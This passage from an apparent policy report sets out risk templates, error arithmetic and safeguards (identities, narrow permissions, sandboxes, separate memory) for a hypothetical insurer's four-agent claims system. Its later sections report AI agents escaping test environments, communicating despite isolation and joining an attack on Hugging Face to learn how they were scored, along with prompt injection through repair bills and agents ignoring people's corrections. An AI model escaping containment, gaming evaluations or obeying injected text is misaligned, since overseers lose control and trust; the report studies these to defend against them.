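The term also has two meanings. IMDA uses it for mapping how untrusted data could move through a system, which a team can do on paper before launch. Reid and colleagues use it for software that labels data with its origin, so that investigators can later find where a problem began. Field 3 needs only the mapping. IMDA refers organisations to a draft addendum from the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore for instructions. The American Chamber of Commerce in Singapore (AmChamSG, 2026) welcomed the idea in its feedback on that draft but asked for more guidance on applying it.

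### The insurer's completed template

Suppose the insurer completes the form before launch, with all four agents running on the same supplier's model.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| 1. Purpose and accountable person | Settle repair claims: 2,000 a day, $800 on average. Errors cost the insurer money or leave customers short. Accountable: head of claims. |
| 2. Inventory of agents | Intake reads customers' documents and writes case notes. Assessment reads notes and policies and sets the amount. Payment reads notes and sends money. Checking reads everything and can return a claim. |
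| 3. Map of links | Intake messages assessment in free text. Assessment delegates to payment. Checking returns claims to assessment. Intake also reaches payment through the case notes. No agent can create another. |
| 4. Shared memory and shared models | All four agents use the case notes and the same model. |
| 5. Outside counterparties and governance tier | Customers' AI assistants can file claims. Federated if the customer has logged in and accepted terms that the insurer can rely on; otherwise open. |
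| 6. Risk factors | Seven present. Unknown: conformity bias, emergent behaviour. Absent: single-user training, because every claim starts in a fresh context. No conflicting goals found. |
| 7. Safeguards | Software blocks payments above the policy's limit. Gap A: nothing verifies bank details taken from case notes. Gap B: nothing compares the payment with the original bill and the deductible. |
| 8. Residual risk | Possibly ten wrong claims a day. The chief risk officer refuses to accept this until the team closes both gaps. |
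| 9. Expiry and reassessment | Six months after launch, or sooner if a model, link, permission or handoff changes. |

Field 5 would be easy to get wrong. Reid and colleagues place a customer's agent in the federated tier only if the customer is authenticated and the business can rely on them to follow its terms. An assistant that files a claim through a public web form belongs in the open tier, where the insurer cannot assume any common rules. The same intake agent may deal with both kinds of agent, in which case the form has to record the open tier.

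The two unknowns in field 6 are as important as the factors that are present. If the form allowed only "present" or "absent", the team would probably have marked both as "absent". The checking agent sees the assessment agent's conclusion before reaching its own, so it might agree too readily. Claims can also pass back and forth between the two agents, and nobody knows what happens after several rounds. The team can settle both questions by testing the whole system.

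The ten wrong claims a day in field 8 come from the earlier estimate for assessment and checking agents that share blind spots. If each error overpays a customer by $350, the insurer loses $3,500 a day, or about 0.2% of what it pays out. Some insurers might accept that loss. The chief risk officer's refusal has more to do with Gap A, because an attacker who discovers it can exploit it on as many claims as they can file.

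The person who accepts the risk should not be the person whose project depends on approval. For example, the chief risk officer, who has to answer for the losses, should sign rather than the head of claims, who wants the system to launch. IMDA notes that some risk always remains and leaves each organisation to decide how much it can tolerate. The template adds only that the person who signs must have the power to refuse.

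### Expiry and reassessment

Assessing risk only before launch works poorly for agents, because conventional risk management requires a complete list of what a system will do, and nobody can write one for an agent. Reid and colleagues report that many agentic systems never get past the experimental stage because assessors will not approve behaviour they cannot characterise. Deployers usually respond by restricting the agent until it fits a traditional assessment, which makes it less useful to them.

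As an alternative, Reid and colleagues suggest treating the agent like an apprentice and gathering evidence of its fitness over time. An expiry date lets a deployer do this within an ordinary approval process. The insurer could approve the system for small claims for three months, then use that record to decide whether to extend the approval. Reid and colleagues acknowledge that, unlike with an apprentice, nobody can discipline an agent or hold it answerable, so a person remains accountable throughout.

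Some changes should end an assessment early. IMDA sorts the triggers for a review into four kinds:

- technical, such as a new model or a modified tool
- environmental, such as a change in the business
- performance-related, such as unusual or worsening behaviour
- regulatory, such as a new legal requirement

It also matches the depth of the review to the change. A refined prompt may need only a light review, while a model update or a change in autonomy may need a full one. A critical change that affects high-stakes decisions may require an immediate new risk assessment.

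Treating prompt refinements as minor changes is risky in a multi-agent system. Suppose someone refines the intake agent's prompt so that it reports repair costs after the deductible. The new wording is clearer for human readers, and the intake agent performs as well as before on its own tests. But the assessment agent still treats the figure as the full bill and subtracts the $350 deductible again, so customers receive too little. A better rule is to review any change, however small, that alters what one agent sends to another. A new link, a new kind of outside counterparty or a wider permission should also trigger a reassessment, as should an update to a shared model, because it changes several agents at once.

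### How earlier templates compare

Many deployers already complete a data protection impact assessment. Article 35 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation requires one before an organisation processes personal data in a way that is likely to put people at high risk. The organisation must describe the processing and its purposes, assess its necessity, proportionality and risks to people, and set out measures to address those risks. If the risk would remain high despite those measures, the organisation must consult the regulator before starting. It must review the assessment when the risk changes.

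The insurer could reuse much of this work in fields 1, 2 and 7. But a data protection assessment focuses on personal data and the people it describes. It would probably identify a leak of medical details between two claims, but it is much less useful for assessing a $350 overpayment, which harms the insurer and benefits the customer. The law also doesn't require a map of which agents can instruct which others.

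US bank guidance came close to such a map long before language models. The Federal Reserve's letter SR 11-7, issued jointly with the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) in 2011, told banks how to manage the risk that a quantitative model is wrong or misused. It recommended an inventory listing each model's purpose, inputs, responsible people and how long it should remain valid. It also warned that risk builds up when models interact or share assumptions, data or methods. That warning anticipates fields 3 and 4, although the letter was written with credit scores and trading models in mind.

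On 17 April 2026, the OCC, the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced that guidance, which banks and their suppliers had relied on heavily, according to the law firm Orrick's summary, *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026). The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) explains that the replacement covers methods that produce quantitative estimates but excludes generative and agentic AI as "novel and rapidly evolving". It is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and supervisors will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it. The agencies promised a request for information that would cover banks' use of AI agents.

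Because of the exclusion, a bank that replaces a conventional credit model with an agent moves the task outside the guidance written for such models, just as the task becomes harder to predict. Agents remain subject to the general expectations for risk management, as the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell points out, but those expectations don't specify what a risk manager should write down. By June, regulators had begun to ask banks about AI in routine examinations, according to PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026), so banks could face questions before they had a form to help them prepare.

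Examiners have since received more detailed material. In September, the umbrella group for state agencies, which supervise about 79% of US banks, published questions, documents and risk tiers that examiners may use for AI (Pape, 2026, *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*). The OCC (2026) has its own framework for examiners, which covers "Super Intelligence" and agents in areas such as payments, fraud detection and credit decisions. It includes permitted uses, supplier risk, documentation, extensions to model risk management and illustrative risk tiers for agents. State attorneys general have urged Congress to take the opposite approach from the federal agencies, which excluded agents (Pape, 2026, *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system*).

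A regulator should let a deployer attach its data protection assessment or model inventory and complete only the fields those documents leave unanswered, so that a company like the insurer doesn't have to describe the same system in three forms. For most organisations, those fields would be the map of links, the shared models, the outside agents and the risk factors that arise between agents.

### Would it become a box-ticking exercise?

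Critics of risk templates argue that organisations learn to produce the right paperwork without changing what they do. New York City's Local Law 144 offers some evidence on how companies respond to such requirements. Since July 2023, the city has enforced the law, which requires employers who use certain automated hiring tools to obtain an annual independent bias audit, publish a summary and notify applicants.

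*Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024) reports that student investigators checked the websites of 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. The law covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human discretion, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs qualify. An investigator who finds no report therefore cannot tell whether the employer is breaking the law, has decided it is exempt, or doesn't use such a tool.

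Enforcement did little to clear this up. In an audit published in December 2025, the New York State Comptroller's office re-examined 32 companies that the city's enforcement agency had already reviewed. The agency had found one case of non-compliance, and the auditors found at least 17 potential cases.

These findings are better evidence that employers avoided the law than that they completed audits as a formality. Most employers in the study produced no paperwork, so the study shows little about whether a completed audit changed how anyone hired. The comparison with an internal template is also imperfect, because a published bias audit can embarrass an employer or help someone sue it. That gives employers a strong reason to decide that the law doesn't apply to them, whereas a deployer that keeps its assessment on file for a supervisor has less to fear from answering honestly.

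A deployer should not be able to leave the scheme without recording it. If the insurer decides that its four agents fall outside the guidance, it should record the decision, the reason and the name of the person who made it. A supervisor could then ask every firm for this one-page record and look into the doubtful ones, instead of guessing why a document is missing.

To discourage box-ticking, the template should ask questions that are hard to answer without looking at the system. The insurer could write "agents have appropriate permissions" without checking the settings, but it would find it much harder to fake an export from the access-control system that lists what each agent can read, write and spend. For the same reason, the map should come with a trace of one real or test claim from the customer's first message to the payment. A supervisor can then follow another claim through the logs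 to quickly tell whether the map is accurate.

Reviewers must also be able to use the form to block a system or require changes. If the chief risk officer has signed every assessment for two years without imposing a condition, either the systems are unusually good or nobody is reading the forms. A supervisor could check this quickly by asking for the most recent assessment that led to a refusal, a delay or a redesign. A firm that treats the template as paperwork will struggle to produce one.

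The template should also be short, because people copy old answers into forms they find too long. A system with two agents and no outside counterparties should need only a couple of pages. The insurer's assessment will need more, mostly for the map, but its staff can skip any link that the permissions make impossible. They should not be able to skip a factor by leaving it blank, because a blank might mean either that the risk is absent or that nobody looked.

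## Turning the answers into a risk rating

A completed template shows how a system could fail, but the head of claims still has to decide how much protection the system needs. Organisations usually base this decision on each risk's likelihood and impact, the two factors in IMDA's definition of risk. Assessors commonly score both from 1 to 5 and multiply the scores. An almost certain failure scores 5 (5 × 1) if its impact is trivial and 25 (5 × 5) if it is ruinous. The organisation then sets requirements for different score ranges, such as senior approval for anything above 15.

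### Why scores for single agents don't combine

Multiplying likelihood by impact works reasonably well for one agent, because the same agent makes the mistake and does the damage. In a group, the likelihood may come from one agent and the impact from another. At the insurer, the intake agent scores 5 for exposure to manipulation and 1 for impact, while the payment agent scores 1 and 5, so each is rated only 5 out of 25.

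Yet a false account number can pass from intake through the case notes to payment. That route starts with a likelihood of 5 and ends with an impact of 5, so it scores 25. Adding the two agents' scores gives only 10, and averaging them gives 5. The assessor therefore has to rate routes instead of agents, using the likelihood at the start of each route and the impact at its end. Only a reliable check along the route should lower the likelihood.

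### How many wrong claims get through

Ordinary mistakes can begin in any agent, so they need a different calculation. Suppose the intake, assessment and payment agents each make a mistake on 1% of claims, independently of one another. A claim comes out right only if all three handle it correctly, which happens with probability 0.99³, or about 97%. The agents get the other 3% or so wrong (1 − 0.99³ = 0.0297), which is about 59 claims a day. The checking agent then catches some of these errors.

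| Checking agent | Share of errors caught | Wrong claims a day | Daily loss at $350 each | Share of payouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 59 | $20,800 | 1.3% |
| Makes different mistakes from the others | 90% | 6 | $2,100 | 0.13% |
| Shares the others' model and blind spots | 50% | 30 | $10,400 | 0.65% |

The ten wrong claims a day in the insurer's template covered only the assessment agent's errors. With all three working agents included, the figure is 30.

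This arithmetic assumes that the three working agents fail independently of one another and that the checking agent fails independently of them. If the working agents tend to fail on the same claims, such as those with handwritten bills, fewer claims go wrong in total. In the extreme case, all three fail on the same 20. However much their failures overlap, the total cannot exceed 60 as long as each agent's failure rate stays at 1%. *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) states this limit as a theorem: a group of *n* agents that work on separate subtasks without checks fails at most *n* times as often as one agent. But if the checking agent fails on the same claims as the agents it checks, more errors get through, and in the extreme case it catches none of the 59.

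The limit of 60 also covers only mistakes that an agent makes on its own. Errors like the misread deductible would not appear in any agent's error rate, so they come on top of the 59.

Errors can also affect many claims at once. *From Spark to Fire* (2026) describes experiments that planted a false statement in the first agent's instructions and tracked how many agents adopted it. In chains of agents, the error spread from one stage to the next. In the paper's model of this spread, an agent is also more likely to adopt a statement that several earlier agents have repeated. If the insurer's agents all consulted a list that gave the wrong deductible for one policy, they could get every claim under that policy wrong and confirm one another's figures. An average of 59 errors a day might then mean a few weeks with almost none followed by a day with hundreds.

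### How alike models' mistakes are

The difference between 6 and 30 wrong claims depends on how much the checking agent's mistakes overlap with the other agents'. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured the 60% agreement between wrong models, mentioned earlier, across 71 models that answered multiple-choice questions. Random guessing would have produced 33%. In another set of 349 models, with more answer options per question, agreement was 42%, compared with 13% for random guessing. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even from different companies. Buying two of the best models may therefore provide less diversity than a deployer expects.

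These percentages help to explain a catch rate, though they are not catch rates themselves. If the checking agent recalculates each claim and returns any claim on which its answer differs, it misses an error only when it arrives at the same wrong amount. If two wrong models agree 60% of the time, the checking agent would miss half the errors only if it failed on 83% of the claims that the other agents got wrong (0.83 × 0.60 ≈ 0.50). If its mistakes were independent, it would fail on about 1% of those claims and miss almost none of the errors. There seems to be no published figure showing where between these extremes a checker that shares the other agents' model falls, so the insurer has to measure its own.

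Adding more checkers and taking a vote can make results worse. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models which failed a legal question chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models got 84.3% of the questions right, while the best single model got 90.5%. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions, but voting could not identify which one. Multiple-choice tests probably overstate the problem for claims, because each question has only three or four wrong options, while a repair bill can be wrong in far more ways.

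The insurer also can't let the checking agent report its own success rate. Kim, Garg and colleagues found that a model used as a judge overrates models less accurate than itself, especially those from its own provider, because it marks a wrong answer as correct whenever it would have given the same one.

### What happens to errors in real groups

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared five arrangements of agents on six sets of tasks, using nine models from 2025 and the same computing budget for each arrangement. A single agent completed 46.6% of the tasks. Several agents that worked separately, with their outputs joined at the end, completed 37%. Groups that checked their work, through an orchestrator, debate or both, completed between 45% and 48%. On average, these groups made 22.7% fewer factual errors than a single agent. That reduction is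 useful but far below the 90% in the insurer's hopeful case.

The study is better known for two larger numbers, an error amplification of 17.2 times for unchecked groups and 4.4 times for groups with an orchestrator. A risk assessor should not use these in a rating, because they estimate how much extra computing work coordination failures cause, not how many more results are wrong. *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* treats them as ratios of error rates, but single agents failed on more than half the tasks, so no group could have failed 17 times as often. The unchecked groups failed about 1.2 times as many tasks as a single agent.

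The kind of task mattered more than the arrangement. Groups with an orchestrator did 80.8% better than a single agent at financial analysis, where agents could study news, company filings and operations in parallel. On a planning task in the game Minecraft, where each step depended on the one before, every kind of group did 39% to 70% worse than a single agent. A claims pipeline is also a sequence of dependent steps, so the insurer should rate a single-agent version alongside its four-agent design, as the simpler version may be safer.

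Checking also reduced some errors more than others. An orchestrator cut omissions of earlier information by about two-thirds but reduced accumulated numerical errors by only a quarter, and numerical errors became more common in the hybrid groups. An insurer worried about deductibles therefore has reason to check amounts with ordinary software.

In *Traceability and Accountability in Role-Specialized Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines*, Barrak (2025) traced errors through a fixed sequence of agents much like the insurer's. A planner proposed an answer to a multiple-choice question, an executor worked through it, and a critic reviewed the result. By comparing each agent's answer with the correct one, Barrak could tell where an error began and whether later agents fixed it or changed a right answer to a wrong one. As planner, OpenAI's GPT-4o got 11% of coding questions wrong and 40% of questions from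 standardised exams. A model's error rate therefore depends on the task, so the insurer can't take its 1% figure from a supplier's brochure.

The critics also introduced errors. Depending on the model, they repaired 2.7% to 5.2% of answers and spoiled 0.25% to 1.9%. Barrak doesn't make clear what the repair rates are a percentage of, so they give little indication of the share of errors a critic catches. If the insurer's checking agent spoiled 0.25% of claims, it would add about five wrong claims a day to the six it missed. At 1.9% it would add nearly 40, and if it also caught only half of the other agents' errors, the insurer would be better off without it. A rating should therefore count the errors a checker introduces as well as those it removes.

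In the same study, fixed formats for handoffs between three agents running on Anthropic's Claude raised accuracy on coding questions from 61% to 98% but made no difference on logic questions. Such formats are worth trying, but adopting them doesn't justify a lower risk rating before testing.

### Canada's scored assessment

Canadian federal departments have to turn their answers into a score. Before a department automates an administrative decision, it must complete the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, a questionnaire whose result determines the department's duties. Under the rules as of May 2026, 65 questions about risk add up to at most 169 points. Another 41 questions about mitigation, such as consultation, audit trails and privacy protection, add up to at most 77. If the department earns at least 80% of the mitigation points, the tool takes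 15% off the risk score. The final score, as a percentage of the maximum, gives one of four levels:

| Level | Impact | Score |
|---|---|---|
| I | Little or none | 0–25% |
| II | Moderate | 26–50% |
| III | High | 51–75% |
| IV | Very high | 76–100% |

Higher levels bring stricter duties, including more human involvement in decisions. Under an earlier version of the Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, a system could make the final decision alone at Levels I and II, but a person had to make it at Levels III and IV. The government amended the directive on 24 June 2025 and added more detailed questions to the tool, according to the Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government*.

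The approach has strengths. Departments that give the same answers get the same level, and they cannot negotiate their duties afterwards. Each department must also repeat the assessment before launch to confirm that it describes the system as built, and must publish the result.

But the thresholds can give very different results for nearly identical systems. A system with 98 risk points, or 58% of the maximum, stays at Level III if it has 61 mitigation points, just short of the 80% mark. If it has 62, the tool cuts its risk score to 83.3, or 49%, and the system drops to Level II. Under the earlier directive, that one point, which might come from one more consultation, would have determined whether a person had to make the final decision.

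The weights are also a matter of judgement. Questions about data can contribute 55 points and questions about impact 52, so a system that handles a lot of personal information may score higher than one that can do more harm. The World Privacy Forum's *AI Governance on the Ground* describes how the Secretariat has revised the criteria and the scoring formula over the years. Reversibility is one of many subjects in the impact section, and the published scoring rules set no minimum level for irreversible decisions.

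### Dayos's three tiers

Dayos, a Singapore-based business automation company, used a much simpler method for an agent that handles its internal IT requests. According to IMDA, the company asked of each type of request how bad a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. Dayos then used the answers to sort the types into three tiers.

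| Tier | Share of requests | Examples | What the agent may do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | Password resets, access requests | Act once the user confirms; a reviewer audits a sample every two weeks |
| 2 | 30% | Corrections to links between systems, failed connections | Diagnose and propose a fix, which an engineer must approve |
| 3 | 10% | Security changes, changes to permissions | Nothing |

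Canada's tool gives a whole system one level, whereas Dayos rates each type of action. Dayos's approach suits agents better because most do both harmless and dangerous things. If the insurer rated its system as a whole, it would have to treat a $90 windscreen repair like a $40,000 payment to a new bank account. Staff can also see directly from the tiers what the agent may do, without interpreting a score.

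The case includes no error rates, so it shows that a company can run such a scheme, but not that the scheme prevents mistakes. Its tiers also depend on judgements that an outsider might dispute. Dayos treats access requests as fully reversible, but someone who has read a confidential file still knows what it said after losing access. Rating actions separately can also hide dangerous combinations. Someone who obtains a password reset and then has an access request granted has in effect changed the company's permissions, a Tier 3 action, in two Tier 1 steps. In a multi-agent system, different agents might handle the two steps, so the assessor should also rate sequences of actions that together achieve something the agents aren't allowed to do directly.

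### From rating to safeguards

A regulator could combine the two methods by asking deployers to rate each consequential action, along with the routes that lead to it, as low, medium or high risk. The insurer might base its ratings on expected loss: low if errors cost less than 0.1% of payouts, medium up to 0.5%, and high above that.

| Band | Safeguards |
|---|---|
| Low | Minimal permissions, complete logs and regular audits of a sample |
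| Medium | The same, plus ceilings on losses and automatic checks at each handoff that leads to the action |
| High | The same, plus a person's approval, or a narrower task that brings the rating down |

With these bands, the insurer's ordinary payments rate as medium if the checking agent catches 90% of errors and high if it catches 50%. The choice of safeguards would then rest on a number nobody has measured. Some facts should therefore set a minimum whatever the calculation gives:

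- If nobody can reliably undo an action, a person must approve it.
- If unverified information from outsiders can reach such an action, the system cannot launch until a reliable check blocks the route.
- If an agent outside any agreed framework takes part, the rating is at least medium.
- If the template has "unknown" against a risk factor, the rating treats the factor as present.
- If a checking agent shares a model with the agents it checks, the rating assumes that it catches nothing until a test on real past mistakes shows otherwise.

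The rule on checking agents would at first put the insurer's ordinary payments in the high band, at 59 wrong claims a day. The insurer can fix this cheaply by testing the checking agent on a few hundred old claims that its staff got wrong.

The rule on irreversible actions needs to define "irreversible" carefully. If it counts every payment as irreversible, the system will stop, because nobody at the insurer can properly review 2,000 payments a day. If the insurer overpays a known customer by $350, it can ask for the money back or deduct it from a later claim, but money sent to a fraudster's account usually can't be recovered. The insurer could therefore require approval only for payments to new accounts and for unusually large sums. If that came to 40 claims a day, a person could examine each one.

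### False precision and gaming

Scores can look much more exact than the evidence behind them. On a scale from 1 to 5, a 4 doesn't mean twice the risk of a 2, so multiplying a likelihood score by a severity score gives a number with no clear meaning. A daily nuisance (likelihood 5, severity 1) and a rare catastrophe (likelihood 1, severity 5) can both score 5, though they need different safeguards.

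Error rates are more meaningful but often rest on small tests. Suppose testers gave each of the insurer's three working agents 200 claims and found two mistakes by each. That result gives the 1% used in the calculation, but it is also consistent with a true rate from about 0.1% to 3.6%. Together, the three agents would spoil about 7 claims a day if all were at the low end and about 200 if all were at the high end. From that range, unlike the single figure of 59.4, the chief risk officer can see that the next step is a larger test. A deployer should report the range and use its upper end to choose the band until it has better data.

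Any threshold also gives people a reason to score just below it. A project team could look for one more mitigation point, or describe one system as four small ones that each fall into the low band. Canada instructs departments using its tool to choose the lowest-scoring option when they don't know an answer, so a team that never investigates whether its system could harm people's health may score better than one that does.

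Outside review can catch some of this. In Canada, experts must review any system at Level II or above before launch, and they examine the assessment itself, according to guidance from the Government of Canada. But a department's own score determines whether the review happens. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* for one system that helps manage a claims workload show 30 risk points under an older version of the tool, which put it at Level I with no peer review. Nothing suggests that this score was wrong, but a department that underrated its system at Level I would avoid review by the experts most likely to notice the error.

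A supervisor should check a random sample of low ratings as well as the high ones. It could also look at many firms' scores together, because a cluster just under a threshold would suggest that teams were working backwards from the rating they wanted.

Override rules are harder to manipulate because they depend on facts about the system, but teams will argue about those facts. For example, the payments team may insist that the insurer can always recover a mistaken payment. The chief risk officer can settle this by asking how much of last year's misdirected money the insurer recovered.

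## Separate identities, limited permissions and isolation

The insurer can block the route from a forged repair bill to its bank account by changing how its agents are connected, without improving any of the models. It can give each agent its own identity, few permissions, a restricted environment and a separate memory, and replace free-text messages with fixed formats. Each of these safeguards misses some failures, so the Australian Signals Directorate and its five partner agencies recommend using several that overlap. They also advise organisations to assume that agents may behave unexpectedly and to plan for it. Kervin reported that Canada made similar recommendations in December 2026 on restricting agents' access and limiting damage.

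### An identity for every agent

If the insurer's four agents shared one account, the records of a fraudulent payment would show that "the claims system" sent it, but not which agent did. The insurer also couldn't block one agent without blocking the other three.

The six agencies recommend giving each agent its own cryptographic key, a secret its software uses to sign requests. The receiving system can verify the signature without learning the secret. A registry lists the approved agents and their roles, and any agent or key missing from it gets no access. Staff should regularly compare the registry with the agents that are running to find any that nobody approved.

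Reid and colleagues also say that each identity should be traceable to a named person who oversees the agent's configuration and behaviour, and that identities should distinguish between running copies of the same agent. If the insurer runs 20 copies of its assessment agent and one picks up a wrong list of deductibles, staff can use that copy's identity to find the claims it handled instead of reopening a whole day's work.

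Identities stop impersonation and make actions traceable, but they don't show why an agent acted. If hidden text in a repair bill manipulates the intake agent, the agent's requests still have valid signatures. The attack may be harder to notice because the logs show a trusted agent doing its usual work. Attackers can also steal keys, especially if several agents share them or nobody changes them.

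### Permissions that are narrow and expire

Least privilege, which means giving each agent only the access its task requires, is one of the better arguments for using several agents. IMDA points out that specialised agents can each have a separate set of tools and permissions, whereas a single agent doing all the work needs access to everything. The insurer's four-agent design might therefore be worth keeping even if a single agent would make fewer mistakes.

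A useful permission specifies the system, whether the agent may read or change data, which records it may use, how much money it may move and how long the permission lasts. The six agencies give the example of a calendar assistant that can see everyone's meetings when it needs only those of the person asking.

The time limit matters because a thief can use a stolen credential until it expires or someone cancels it. At the insurer's normal pace, a permanent credential for the payment agent would let a thief send out $160,000 an hour. A credential that covers one claim, allows at most $800 and expires after a minute would limit the loss to $800, and the thief would gain nothing if it also fixed the recipient's account. The agencies therefore recommend temporary credentials that expire when a job ends, and advise issuing credentials for high-impact actions only at the moment of use.

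The system that holds the money or data should enforce these limits. If the payment agent's own software checked the $800 ceiling, anyone who took over that software could remove the ceiling. Where limits are enforced also matters for the agents IMDA describes that operate a computer and browser as a person would. These agents can do almost anything their user accounts allow, so a short list of approved tools does little to restrict them, and the deployer has to restrict the accounts instead.

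Agents' permissions also tend to grow. In one hypothetical case from the six agencies, a company gives a procurement agent broad access to its finances, email and contracts to reduce friction, and reviews that access only at launch. An attacker who compromises a minor tool in the agent's workflow can then change contracts and approve payments.

Narrow permissions can still be dangerous in combination. If the intake agent could change the bank account on file for a customer and the payment agent could pay only that account, each permission would look reasonable alone, but together they would let a forged bill redirect the money. Reid and colleagues therefore recommend limiting what agents can do collectively. At the insurer, no agent should be able to change the account on file; customers would do that themselves after logging in and confirming their identity.

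### Delegation and the confused deputy

When one agent delegates a task to another, it should pass on only the part of its authority that the task needs. If *A* is the set of actions an agent may authorise and *T* is the set the task requires, the next agent should receive at most the overlap, *A* ∩ *T*. If every handoff follows this rule, no agent receives more authority than the agent that delegated to it.

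The insurer could do this with a signed permit. When a claim opens, ordinary software issues a permit that names the claim, the customer's account on file and the policy's limit of, say, $5,000. The assessment agent can add restrictions, such as a maximum payment of $800, but cannot remove any. The payment system releases money only if the request meets every restriction on the permit. To keep such permits from accumulating, the six agencies advise giving each delegation an expiry time and recording who granted what to whom. They would also bar agents from changing their own privileges.

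This arrangement helps with the confused-deputy problem, in which an agent uses its own authority on behalf of someone who lacks it. The six agencies describe an update agent with permission to change files on every company device. An employee outside the privileged IT group asks it to install a security patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both, destroying records that might have revealed an attack.

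The agent had permission to delete the logs, so a check of the agent's permissions alone would have approved the request. A better check would also have verified whether this employee had permission to order the deletion. It would have allowed the patch, if employees may request one, and refused the rest.

Reid and colleagues recommend repeating this check at every privileged action, especially after a handoff, a delay, a retry or a change of context. A message from another agent does not prove that anyone authorised its contents, and an approval from an hour ago may no longer be valid because circumstances may have changed. If a customer reports a stolen identity while the insurer is processing a claim, the resulting freeze must stop the payment, even though the permit was valid when the claim opened.

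The payment system should check whether the insurer's assessment agent is allowed to order each particular payment. It is allowed if the insurer has assigned it the claim, the amount is within the limit and the money is going to the account on file. A rule that an agent may request only what it could do itself would block every claim, because the assessment agent has no power to pay.

An agent that can create other agents might get around these rules by launching one that has a permission it lacks and passing the task on. Deriving the new agent's permissions from its creator's prevents this, but giving every new agent the same standard set does not.

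Even a perfect check of an agent's authority does not catch ordinary errors. If the assessment agent fails to subtract the deductible and orders a payment of $1,150, the payment goes through because the amount is below the policy's limit.

### Sandboxes with restricted access

A sandbox is an environment in which a program can reach only specified files, systems and network addresses. The operating system and network enforce these limits. An agent in the sandbox can generate a request to any website, but only requests to approved addresses are allowed through.

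The insurer's intake agent needs a sandbox most, because it opens documents from strangers. These may contain a prompt injection, text written to make an agent follow an outsider's instructions. An issue brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, notes that agents on public channels are more exposed to untrusted input. The intake agent doesn't need the internet, the payment system or any claim except the current one, so its sandbox should block access to all three.

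In another scenario from the six agencies, an attacker compromises an outside company's scheduling component that a customer-support agent uses. The agent keeps relying on permissions that the system checked only at start-up, so the attacker can reach customers' account details. The agents are barely separated from one another, so the attacker then moves on to those that handle billing and refunds. A sandbox around each agent would probably have protected the refunds, but the account details would still have been exposed. The agencies also advise denying agents write access to logs, so that a compromised agent cannot erase evidence.

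Every useful sandbox has openings, because the agent inside must be able to send out its work. The intake agent, for example, must pass on each claim. If it does so in free-text notes, a malicious instruction can leave the sandbox along with the facts of the claim. Access to the same file store also makes two sandboxes less separate, even if a diagram shows them as isolated.

### What happened at Hugging Face

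In August 2026, METR counted about 1,200 supposedly isolated OpenAI agents that had communicated with each other and about 700 that had joined the attack on Hugging Face. The incident was therefore as much a failure of isolation as a break-in. The agents' main aim seems to have been to learn how the evaluation was scoring them.

The investigation also shows how hard such an event is to reconstruct. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that investigators had six days to examine 1,300 transcripts of the agents' reasoning and over 70,000 posts, counting both messages and files. One investigator said they relied heavily on AI to do it. They concentrated on the week of 7 to 13 July, but OpenAI had noticed agents breaking out of their test environments as early as May.

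Those earlier signs are the most useful part for a deployer. Calling a system isolated describes what its designers intended, and the only way to learn whether the barriers work is to try to get past them. A single escape during a test should count as evidence that the barrier has failed, even if it did no harm. The insurer is unlikely to face 700 agents with strong hacking skills, but a misconfigured file store could connect its sandboxes even if the agents had no such skills.

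Containment testing, which Reid and colleagues recommend, can find such faults. Security specialists take the place of the agent's model and try to break out using only the tools the agent would have. The insurer could start with simpler checks that anyone in its IT department can run. From inside the intake agent's sandbox, a tester could try to open an outside website, read another customer's claim and contact the payment system. The tester could also leave a harmless marked file there and check whether it appears elsewhere.

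The six agencies advise regular assessments of whether agents can bypass filters, human approval and barriers to communication. They also warn that agents may behave differently during evaluations. If an agent never tries to cross a barrier, the barrier has not been tested, so there is good reason to have people and ordinary scripts try to cross it too. One of the six, the Australian Signals Directorate, has a separate publication on test environments, *Securing AI testing environments*.

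*Scientists want tighter controls after AI containment failures* (Kervin, 2026) reports that Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and more than 400 colleagues have called for models capable of hacking to have no internet access by default. This would rule out some useful work, such as research on the web, unless someone approved an exception, but it would not hinder an agent that reads repair bills.

In the Axios article, the researcher Ajeya Cotra instead calls for minimum standards so that models no longer have an incentive to cheat on tests. The two proposals are compatible, but most deployers cannot act on Cotra's. The insurer, for example, buys its model and cannot retrain it, but it can disconnect a sandbox from the internet in an afternoon.

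### Separate memory

Agents can also affect one another through what they remember. An agent's context is the text its model is working from, and many agents also save notes for later. If the insurer's assessment agent handled 50 claims in one long context, details of one customer's injury could end up in a letter to another customer. Reid and colleagues cite work by Yang and colleagues, which found that models become much worse at withholding information during long interactions, so a short test may miss the problem.

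The simplest safeguard is to start every claim with an empty context and delete that context when the claim closes, because an agent cannot reveal another customer's details if it has never received them. The harness, the software around the model, can enforce this however the model behaves.

The insurer can also give its agents placeholders in place of sensitive values. A letter-writing agent would write "we have paid [account on file]", and ordinary software would insert the last digits of the account number after checking that the recipient may see them. The agent never handles the real number, so an attacker cannot trick the agent into revealing it.

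Agents that work together still need to share some information, and shared files can spread false beliefs, as the AI Village's imaginary mailing list showed. Reid and colleagues suggest labelling each shared item with its creator and the evidence behind it. A label would have shown that Claude Sonnet had created the empty file rather than found it. They also point out that the label would not have fully solved the problem, since the agents ignored people who told them directly that there was no list.

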